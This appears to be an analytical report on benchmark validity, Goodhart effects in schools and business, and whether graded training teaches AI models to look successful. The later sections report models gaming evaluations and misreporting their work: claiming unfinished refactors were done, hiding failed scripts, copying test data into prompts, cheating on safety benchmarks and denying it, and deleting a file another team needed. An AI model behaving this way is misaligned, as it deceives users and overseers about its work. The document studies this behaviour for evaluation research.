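The philosophers in Weinberg's study changed what they counted as philosophical thinking as they read more AI writing. A popular benchmark can similarly change what a whole field counts as good reasoning. Researchers at first treat a high score as evidence of good reasoning, but after enough papers and product launches, they may come to define good reasoning by what the benchmark rewards.

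### From one benchmark to the next

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A typical problem might state that a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, and ask for the total. A program checks whether the model's answer is 36. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. The phenomenon being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

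The meaning of "reasoning" can shrink to fit such a test in four steps:

1. Researchers who want to measure reasoning choose tasks that are easy to collect and score, such as word problems with one answer.
2. Developers compare models on the benchmark, keep the versions that do best, and train on similar problems.
3. Papers and product announcements describe the winning model as better at reasoning.
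4. Once models approach full marks, researchers build a harder benchmark. They look for problems of the same sort that current models fail, and they treat agreement with the old benchmark as a sign that the new one works.

Suppose a problem leaves out how many loaves the baker sold in the afternoon. A good reasoner would notice and ask. If neither the old benchmark nor the new one contains such problems, both can rank the same model first without testing this ability.

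Some of these steps are easier to document than others. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused material from earlier ones and 7.7% took all their questions from another benchmark. On the third step, Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

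Benchmarks have also shaped AI research as a whole. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from the Pentagon's research agency showed that AI methods did no better than simple statistics, which helped cause a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom.

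It is harder to establish whether benchmarks change what researchers mean by "reasoning". A researcher can report a GSM8K score under that heading for convenience without believing that reasoning consists only of solving word problems. Studies of managers give some idea of when people stop distinguishing a measure from what it is meant to measure.

### Surrogation

Surrogation is the habit of treating a measure as the thing it measures. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term in *Lost in Translation*, a 2012 paper on how companies pay their managers. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to believe that the customer survey score *is* customer satisfaction.

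Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers were more prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents, when their pay depended on the measure. Greed does not fully explain the habit, because it persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money. Basing pay on several measures of the same strategy reduced the additional surrogation caused by the incentive. Tayler and others later found that people can start to surrogate just from seeing a measure, even when no pay is attached to it.

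Jeremiah Bentley's experiments, published in 2019, suggest how the belief forms. People who earned money for raising a measure changed their decisions to suit it, and then came to believe more strongly that it drove the real outcome. They may have adopted this belief to avoid the discomfort of pursuing a number they thought was wrong. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted those decisions less and were less prone to treat the measure as if it were the outcome.

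Surrogation can do serious damage. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many products it sold to each customer. Tayler and Michael Harris argue that managers came to pursue that number instead of the relationships, which led to a major scandal over fraudulent accounts. But executives sometimes encourage surrogation by giving managers a dashboard of figures to watch, and this may help at lower levels of a company if the figures fit the strategy well.

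All of this research concerns business, so it applies to AI laboratories only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because a team that has spent a year raising a reasoning score has a strong motive to believe that the score measures reasoning. Surrogation also makes reward hacking harder to catch, because people who no longer distinguish score from quality have no reason to look for a gap between them.

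### Teaching to the test

Schools have the longest record of what happens when a test becomes a goal. Donald Campbell, whose law appeared earlier, gave an example from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who were behind at school and earned money for each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found them teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

The contractors replied that everyone had agreed the goal was to raise scores on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but it follows directly from using the test to define the goal. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but he wrote that they lost that value when the scores became the goal.

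Teachers can inflate scores without cheating, because a test covers only a sample of what students should learn. Suppose a course teaches 100 skills and the test covers 20 of them. A student knows 50 skills, including 10 of the 20 on the test, and the teacher has time to teach 10 more.

| What the teacher does | Test score | Skills known |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50 |
| Teaches 10 skills from across the course | 60% | 60 |
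| Teaches the 10 missing skills on the test | 100% | 60 |
| Does the same, while the student forgets 10 untested skills | 100% | 50 |

In the third row the student has learned something, but the score overstates how much. In the fourth, the score has doubled, but the student knows no more than before. A second test on a fresh sample of the 100 skills would show this, because its expected score in each row equals the number of skills the student knows.

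In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools largely according to changes in their scores on a state test called KIRIS. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the large gains were real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998). They compared the gains with results on other tests, including the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in every state and has no direct consequences for their schools.

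Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and fell slightly on the national one, Education Week (2008) reported. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

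Kentucky's experience matters for rubrics because KIRIS followed the state's curriculum standards and, unlike a conventional multiple-choice exam, asked students to perform some more complex tasks. Koretz explained in another article (Education Week, 2008) that even when a test matches the curriculum well, scores become inflated if teachers neglect other material that matters. Teachers can do this whenever they can predict the test's content, format or scoring. The teacher in the example above could not have chosen which 10 skills to skip without knowing which 20 would be on the test.

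*Source of Lake Wobegon* blames inflated test scores on lax test security rather than high stakes. If stakes were the cause, it argues, inflation should be worse in states with higher stakes and in grades closer to an important exam. These are reasonable ways to check, but the two explanations are compatible. High stakes give a school a reason to exploit the knowledge of the test that lax security lets it get. An AI benchmark whose questions are on the public internet has both high stakes and very poor security.

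### When pressure improved learning

In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) review the American evidence and find that test pressure often affected results even on tests that schools had no reason to prepare for. This suggests that the pressure did more than inflate scores. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every state judge its schools by test results. One study compared states that were new to such a system with states that already had one, and found that elementary mathematics scores improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation on NAEP, one of these tests. That is enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

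The benefits sometimes lasted. In Texas in the 1990s, schools at risk of a "low performing" label raised their students' scores, and those students were more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing Texas schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak students into categories exempt from the test.

Exams required for high school graduation, by contrast, did not improve achievement and modestly reduced graduation rates. Schools also took time from untested subjects, and some concentrated on students just below the pass mark, though not every study found this. In Chicago, a study of suspicious score patterns concluded that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated.

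Experts still disagree about the overall result. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that effects on low-stakes tests were small, and close to zero in several programmes. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because newer studies found larger effects and partly because they do not consider 0.2 standard deviations small.

Minimum competency tests in American schools changed what counted as good enough. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states required these tests, which set a basic standard that students typically had to reach to graduate. In 1983, the federal report *A Nation at Risk* complained that the minimum tended to become the maximum, meaning that the least a student should know had become the aim of teaching.

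More recent data suggests moderate inflation. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state tests overstated two-year changes on NAEP by 0.05 standard deviations. At that rate, the gap would reach 0.25 after ten years, about as much as the estimated benefit of No Child Left Behind. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since the two kinds of test cover different material.

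A biased test can still provide useful information. NAEP samples relatively few students, so about half of the variation in its two-year trends is noise. Almost every student takes the state test, and reardon and colleagues show that state results, suitably adjusted, can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own figures do. The adjustment depends on comparing state results with NAEP, because otherwise nobody would know how far the state tests were off.

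### Writing to the rubric

Most of these tests scored answers against a key. Marking essays by criteria, which educators have debated for decades, is the closest parallel to training language models on rubrics. In *Writing to the Rubric* (1999), the American researcher Linda Mabry argued that scoring rubrics in state writing tests were standardising writing. Students who followed the rubric tended to score well, but their writing could be empty.

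In 2007, Harry Torrance described a related problem in British colleges and workplace training. Tutors explained the criteria in detail, commented on drafts and coached learners until they met each requirement. This helped more people gain qualifications, but it also let learners pass by meeting the criteria one at a time with a great deal of help. Torrance argued that compliance with the criteria was replacing learning.

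D. Royce Sadler's objection, in a 2009 paper on preset criteria, would apply even if every student were sincere and every marker careful. An experienced marker may judge an essay brilliant overall and then find that its rubric scores add up to a mediocre total, or the reverse, often because of a quality the rubric doesn't list. An essay on free will might be memorable because it shows that two opposing arguments share a mistaken assumption, but someone writing a rubric would be unlikely to think of this before reading the essay. Adding a criterion for shared assumptions would help with that essay but not with the next one that has a quality nobody anticipated.

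Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson replied to such critics in a 2020 review of the arguments against rubrics. They found that much of the criticism rested on personal experience or anecdote rather than on systematic studies. Critics also tended to think of rubrics as rigid grading tools, whereas many teachers use them to help students plan and revise their work.

This reply is stronger against Mabry than against Sadler. Mabry's claim that rubrics make students' writing emptier needs experimental evidence, so a lack of experiments weakens it. Sadler's point is mainly that a list of criteria fixed in advance can't cover every merit, and a marker can see this from a single essay whose merit the list misses. Panadero and Jonsson's defence also depends on how people use a rubric. A student can understand a rubric's purpose and ignore a criterion that doesn't fit, but a model trained by reinforcement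 learning learns only from the score, which resembles the rigid use the critics had in mind.

Automated marking removes even the marker's chance to object. In *Stumping E-Rater*, published in 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues invited writing experts to fool e-rater, a program that scored essays by features of their language and organisation. They found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low. One successful essay repeated the same text many times. Twenty-five years later, the model that Ryu and colleagues trained did much the same, recommending the same antihistamines four times in one answer.

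The experts were trying to expose the program's weaknesses, so their success does not show how often ordinary students gamed it. But a policy in training has far more chances than any student to find such tricks by accident.

### What AI benchmarks define

Bean and colleagues studied the construct validity of AI benchmarks, a concept from educational testing that means the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model". GPT-4o mini and then people screened the results, leaving 445 papers that each presented a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each one.

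Reasoning was among the most popular subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Overall, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Combining the two figures gives the position for all 445:

- about 41% had a widely accepted definition;
- about 37% had a contested one;
- about 22% had none.

A benchmark can rest on a contested definition without being flawed. Philosophers do not agree on what good moral reasoning is either, and designers who waited for them to agree would never release a benchmark. But readers may forget the definition and remember only the name. If a paper defines reasoning as solving logic puzzles, its results can be sound for puzzles and still mislead hospital staff who see only the heading "reasoning".

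The tasks and scoring methods were also narrow. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. A language model served as a judge in 17.1%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences between models could be due to chance. About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

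These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed moderately (kappa of 0.52). The sample ends in 2024, before rubrics became common in training, so it probably understates how often language models now act as judges.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is to define the phenomenon being tested precisely, score its parts separately and state what the benchmark leaves out. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest saying what the phenomenon is not, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Another recommendation is to measure only that phenomenon. If a model must reply in a strict computer format, it may get an answer wrong because of the format, so researchers should test formatting separately or allow retries.

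Another recommendation is that questions represent the whole range of the task. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that borrows these problems does not test how well a model handles awkward numbers. Researchers who reuse old questions should explain what they changed and compare results on the original and revised versions. The remaining recommendations cover questions that leak into training data, statistical comparison, error analysis, and an explicit argument that the benchmark is valid.

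Following this advice would break the loop where researchers choose the tasks, but developers could still train on the resulting benchmark. Kentucky's test was based on explicit standards, and its scores still became inflated. Ho and Polikoff credit earlier work by Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence of a test's validity gathered when stakes are low is not enough to justify using the test for accountability. By the same logic, a benchmark that was valid when it was released needs to be checked again once developers compete on it.

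### Three accounts of a valid reasoning test

How to do such a check depends on what validity means, and psychologists have disagreed about that since the 1950s. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Suppose a developer publishes 500 logic puzzles as a test of reasoning.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations with other abilities and with observable behaviour. On this view, the developer should set out the network before writing any puzzles. A leading theory of human intelligence divides reasoning into narrower tasks, including logical deduction, continuing a sequence and planning several steps ahead, and relates it to other abilities such as working memory. Puzzle scores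 should therefore correlate more strongly with scores on planning and sequences than with scores on, for example, recalling capital cities. A test made only of puzzles would fail to represent reasoning because it covers only logical deduction.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the ability to the conclusions people draw from a score. If a hospital wants to use the puzzle score to choose a model for checking diagnoses, it needs evidence for every link in a chain:

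1. the scoring is accurate;
2. the model would do about as well on other puzzles of the same kind;
3. doing well on puzzles predicts doing well on diagnoses;
4. choosing a model by this score leads to better care, taking side effects into account.

The same score could be valid for one purpose but not for another. A company that sells puzzle books, for example, needs only the first two links.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account is the most demanding. It requires that reasoning ability exist in the model and that differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but Freiesleben considers this too little to support claims about reasoning in general.

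Freiesleben prefers the network for language models because it gives meaning to a disputed term without claiming that anything in the model corresponds to it. He also notes that testing one model on many tasks is much easier than testing one person on them. He acknowledges that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model than in a human.

Kearns shows that when researchers apply the statistical methods of intelligence testing to language models, they tend to find one dominant factor behind all the scores, which largely reflects model size. Larger models are better at both logic puzzles and recalling capital cities, so the two scores can correlate strongly even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. This model removed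 the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts capabilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. A network for language models would need this kind of correction.

A network is also weak if all its tests come from the same loop. Ten benchmarks made of problems with one answer will score a model consistently even if it never notices missing information. The chain of inferences does better here because its third link requires a comparison with actual diagnoses. It also best fits scores used for training, since it treats the consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. But it doesn't define "reasoning" precisely, and a hospital that has established all four links still doesn't know whether the model can plan a research project. Freiesleben considers the accounts complementary and expects the chain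 to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical effects of scores.

### What benchmarks can still do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they led to progress despite their faults.

Part of his answer is that rankings are often more reliable than scores. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. People relying on the old benchmark would have overestimated how often a model would be right, but they would usually have picked the better model, which is all that much of the progress in machine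 learning required.

The new ImageNet test closely resembled the old one. Rankings are less certain to carry over from benchmarks to paid work. For example, two models could tie on an index of benchmarks but average 80% and 65% when a research company gives them tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand.

The tied benchmark scores would have hidden a large difference in how useful the two models were to this company, but the hand grades would not explain that difference. The weaker model's training may have fitted the benchmarks more closely, or the stronger model may be better at this company's kind of research, in which case another company's tasks could produce the opposite result. Hand grading is also a proxy, based on one organisation's idea of good work. And a comparison of two tied models could not rule out that the index predicts usefulness when models' scores are far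 apart.

Even if such gaps are common, benchmarks can narrow a long list of models to a few, which an employer can then try on its own work. A developer that lets software choose each new version by benchmark score alone skips that trial.

### Improvement without outside feedback

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, asks what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves inside a data centre, largely cut off from the economy. Many forecasters expect such systems to become superhuman at almost everything soon afterwards. Reed expects them to become superhuman at benchmarks. His argument has three parts:

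- AI systems get good at what they practise, and skill in one field carries over poorly to others.
- For most work, companies lack the data that would let a model practise.
- Simulation cannot supply this data, because only the real world can show whether an attempt succeeded.

On the second point, Reed distinguishes writing about a task from records of doing it. The internet contains plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, and Claude writes fluently about the game but does not play it especially well. He suggests that learning most jobs from text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, since the work itself is text. On the third point, he argues that some information does not exist until people act. For example, no simulation can reveal which product customers will prefer if they have not yet made up their minds.

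Reed's main evidence that benchmark gains fail to carry over is SWE-bench, the programming benchmark. He notes that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass its automatic tests, and he infers that scores can rise while the share of code maintainers would accept does not. The rejection rate matches METR's adjusted estimate, but METR's data don't support the inference. Maintainers' approval rose along with the test scores, though perhaps more slowly, which suggests that the scores exaggerate real progress.

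The record of schools is also mixed. Reading gains in Kentucky did not appear on the national test, but mathematics gains under No Child Left Behind did, so optimising for a test sometimes produces skills that are useful elsewhere. The teachers had one advantage over Reed's data centre, because they saw their students every day and could notice when a child who passed the test could not read.

The first part of Reed's argument is the most doubtful. Kearns's dominant factor means larger models tend to be better at many things at once, which is hard to explain if each skill needs separate practice. Reed could answer that larger models have usually also learned from more text, and so have had more practice at everything. He points out that companies now build training exercises one failure at a time, and that one supplier describes spending a week of an engineer's time on each one. This suggests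 broad improvement has become harder, but companies might also do this because targeted exercises are the quickest way to fix a fault customers complain about.

Reed's conclusion also depends on how isolated the data centre is. reardon and colleagues found that a small, noisy national test every two years was enough to estimate how far the state tests exaggerated progress. A laboratory might correct its benchmarks with occasional results from hospitals, courts or factories, without deploying its models throughout the economy. This would work only while the relation between benchmark scores and real-world performance stayed fairly stable, and a system that rewrites its own training methods could change that relation before the next check.

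A small experiment could test Reed's argument. An automated research system would improve a model over several rounds using only a fixed set of benchmarks. After each round, experts would grade the model on real tasks, and the system would see neither the tasks nor the grades. Suppose the benchmark score rises by 10 points each round. If the experts' grades rise by 5 points each time, the benchmarks overstate progress by a constant factor and Reed is wrong about where the process leads. If the grades rise by 5 points, then 2, then not at all, he is right about that set of benchmarks. For a second group of models, the research system would also receive a few of the experts' grades after each round, which would show how much outside feedback it takes to keep benchmark scores and experts' grades rising together.

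## Whether graded training teaches models to look successful

A model that has learned to satisfy a judge may keep writing for a judge when its reader is a user who just wants the work done. There is some evidence that such habits spread. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat, then on coding tasks from a developer's real training process. As the model learned to cheat, unwanted behaviour increased on all six of the researchers' tests for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar finding that Anthropic published in August 2026. The invented documents gave the model a head start on cheating, so the experiment shows that the habit can spread but not how often it does in ordinary training.

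A milder habit, making work look better than it is, would affect far more users.

### Work that only looks finished

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that apparent-success-seeking is already common in AI models. He uses the term for a model aiming to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other goals. In his experience, models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They tend to skip difficult parts of a task when the omission is hard to notice.

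For example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model described the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the restructuring, it said it had not.

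In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported only that the task was done.

Greenblatt often has a second copy of the model review the first one's work. The reviews are usually fairly accurate, but a persuasive write-up sometimes convinces the reviewer that the first model achieved something it did not. This occasionally happens even when he tells the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place. When a model launches its own reviewer, it sometimes gives instructions that make the review less critical.

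Choosing among several attempts can make this worse, just as it favours answers with rare, large scoring errors. If 5% of attempts cheat and those always look best to the reviewer, the reviewer will pick a cheating attempt out of eight about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). Greenblatt reports more cheating when he uses such methods, though he also uses them on harder tasks.

His evidence is mostly his own use of Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, and other people's impressions. He gives many examples but no systematic count. He often runs models unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks, which he acknowledges makes the problems more common and more visible than in typical use. He reports that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more. However, he started giving models different work at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which may explain part of the difference.

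Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a larger collection of complaints, with 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps). A language model labelled 6.0% of the reports as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. People also report only what they notice, and a deleted file is easier to notice than a false claim of success.

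### How grading could reward silence

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a task has one difficult part, which the policy gets right 30% of the time. The judge gives 1 point if that part works. It deducts 1 point if the part visibly fails or the policy reports skipping it, but it detects only a quarter of unreported omissions.

| What the policy does | Expected points |
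|---|---|
| Attempts the part | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 |
| Skips it and says so | −1 |
| Skips it and says nothing | −0.25 |

Training would favour omitting the part without saying so. If the judge detected more than 40% of unmentioned omissions, attempting the part would become the better choice. But admitting an omission would still score worse than concealing it unless the judge penalised concealed omissions more heavily. At a detection rate of one in four, the penalty for a concealed omission would have to be more than four times the penalty for an admitted one.

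Greenblatt infers incentives like these from how the models behave, not from records of their training. The rubric experiments provide some support for this inference. For example, Llama 4 Maverick habitually declared its own answers compliant. But the experiments tested policies on prompts similar to their training prompts, so they do not show that this behavior persists in a long project for a real user.

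He gives about a 70% chance that within a year developers will have greatly reduced the behaviour, or that it will at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for 2027 models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks would not be enough to confirm them.

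Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the work, and checking it is not much easier than doing it. Most conceptual questions fit this description. He adds that current models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, and he thinks this has a partly separate cause.

### A test with a spam filter

A later experiment tried to measure the behaviour in an everyday task. A developer had asked a coding assistant to improve a spam filter, a prompt with a few labelled example messages. The assistant copied messages from the test set into the prompt, which raised the test score without making the filter better at recognising new spam.

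The developer then recreated the situation with four models, running each 20 times. The request included 20 test messages and asked for about ten new examples unlike the existing ones. A second message complained that some examples were identical to test cases and asked for genuinely new ones.

| Model | Copied test messages | Disclosed the copying | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
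| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Sonnet 5 did not copy any messages outright, but some of its examples closely followed the messages' patterns. The sample is too small to show that the first two models never copy. A model that copied in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not copying in any of 20 runs.

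Some of the copying may have been a misunderstanding, since the test messages were part of the request. That explanation is less plausible for the five runs where a model copied again after the complaint. In one of those runs, the model introduced the copied messages as "genuinely new".

The experiment counted copying but did not measure how much it inflated the score. The developer proposes measuring the inflation by testing each revised filter on both the visible messages and a fresh set. If a filter labelled 95% of the visible messages correctly but only 78% of the fresh ones, apparent success would exceed real success by 17 percentage points. Repeating this with more tasks and newer models would show whether the gap shrinks as models improve.

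GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 also received the complaint, although they had not copied anything, and neither ever objected to the false accusation. This slightly weakens Greenblatt's argument that when a model immediately admits to unfinished work, it may have known about the omission "at some level". The model may partly have been agreeing with the user, though the admissions he describes were correct.

Other models admit cheating less readily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace checking its work.

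### Reflexes, imitation and limited ability

One rival explanation is that training instils fixed habits rather than a pursuit of apparent success. If judges reliably reward a confident list of achievements, a model can learn to write one every time, without inferring what a particular reader wants. If a user made it clear that the lists were annoying, a model with this habit would keep writing them, whereas a model pursuing apparent success would try something else.

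Greenblatt's own account is closer to this than his term suggests. He does not think the models have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage work on purpose, and he attributes much of the behaviour to a jumble of habits that did well in training. The overselling continued despite his instructions, which fits a habit. But when he required the model to complete a checklist before stopping, it gave one excuse after another for stopping early, including nonexistent time limits, which looks more like adapting to an obstacle.

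Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its benchmarks because the model cheated so often. Yet a programmer who used Sol almost every day said he had never seen it cheat. He often used it to discuss software design, where there is no answer key, but he said he hadn't seen it cheat when writing code either, so a lack of opportunity probably isn't the whole explanation.

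The programmer also noticed that, on the same task, a model exploited faults in the scoring when a program gave it a numerical score after each attempt. When he instead put the scoring rubric in the prompt as a description of what he wanted, the results were much closer to his intentions. He did not study this systematically, but a controlled comparison would be easy to run.

Some of the behaviour may come from what a model has just read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully were then given a new problem and no record of anyone else's work. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. This happened without any retraining, so one misleading report could lead to others in a long project like Greenblatt's,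 where agents read each other's output. But imitation can't explain why 32% of agents cheated without having seen another agent do it.

The remaining explanation is limited ability. A model that can't do part of a task, or can't tell that its attempt has failed, will produce misleading reports even if it has no tendency to oversell. Which tasks people consider hard to check may also depend on what models can do. One researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing a 2018 experiment and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and a judge that can see only six pixels picks the winner.

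Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, and all three GPT-5.6 attempts largely reproduced it. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have told them apart, so in 2023 the task might have seemed impossible to grade. GPT-4 Turbo often wrote placeholder functions instead of the code for the hardest parts, which resembles the skipping that Greenblatt describes.

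This supports the ability explanation, but only for one programming task with definite requirements. The later models had also received more training of other kinds, so ability may not be the only reason they stopped skipping parts. Greater ability can also help a model cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways.

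By changing only what a model is told about its audience, an experiment could test whether the model is trying to look successful, does so by reflex, or lacks the ability to do the work. Researchers would choose tasks that the model completes reliably when a program checks every part. They would then tell the model that a person will read only its summary, but secretly check the full work. They would add in half of these runs that the reader likes confident summaries, and in the other half that the reader distrusts confident summaries and rewards admissions of error.

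| Change | If the model pursues apparent success | If it has a reflex | If it lacks ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a full check to a reader who sees only the summary | It skips more of the work | It skips about as much as before | It still completes the work |
| From a reader who likes confidence to one who rewards admissions | It boasts less and may invent errors to admit | It boasts as much as before | Its report changes only if its work does |

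Confessions to errors the model had not made would be the most revealing result, because a model that was merely following the reader's wishes would have no reason to invent them. If the model skipped work only on harder tasks, and did so equally often whatever the researchers told it, limited ability would be the better explanation. Running each task with and without a visible score would also show whether the behaviour depends on the task looking like a test.

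### Gray Swan's tracker

Tests of newer models provide some evidence on how common cheating is. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. This benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

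In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
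| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to come from sampling error. If all these companies train their models on graded tasks, as is now usual, such training does not always produce agents that cheat often.

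The tracker does not show why the rates differ. OpenAI may use rewards that are harder to game, or it may train its models specifically against cheating. Its models might also recognise that a scenario is a test and behave better as a result. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still notice that a situation looks artificial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

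The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 fits Greenblatt's forecast that the behaviour will probably decline, but doesn't confirm it. He expects most of the trouble on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and the scenarios stay the same while models improve.

The tracker also doesn't settle his prediction about the tasks that are hardest to check. In Gray Swan's scenarios, cheating is a definite event, such as tampering with the scorer or deleting a file. But in an essay on free will, a model can present a weak argument confidently and leave out the best objection to it without breaking any rule. A model that scores 0% on the tracker could still do this, or could give a company a polished strategy that depends on an assumption nobody examined.

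Researchers could test whether graded training teaches models to look successful by having one group of readers rate models' essays after a few minutes and experts rate the same essays after studying them closely. If the hurried readers' ratings rose with newer models while the experts' ratings stayed flat, the models would be getting better mainly at looking good. The experts would also have to report where they disagreed.

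METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, which covers agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act.

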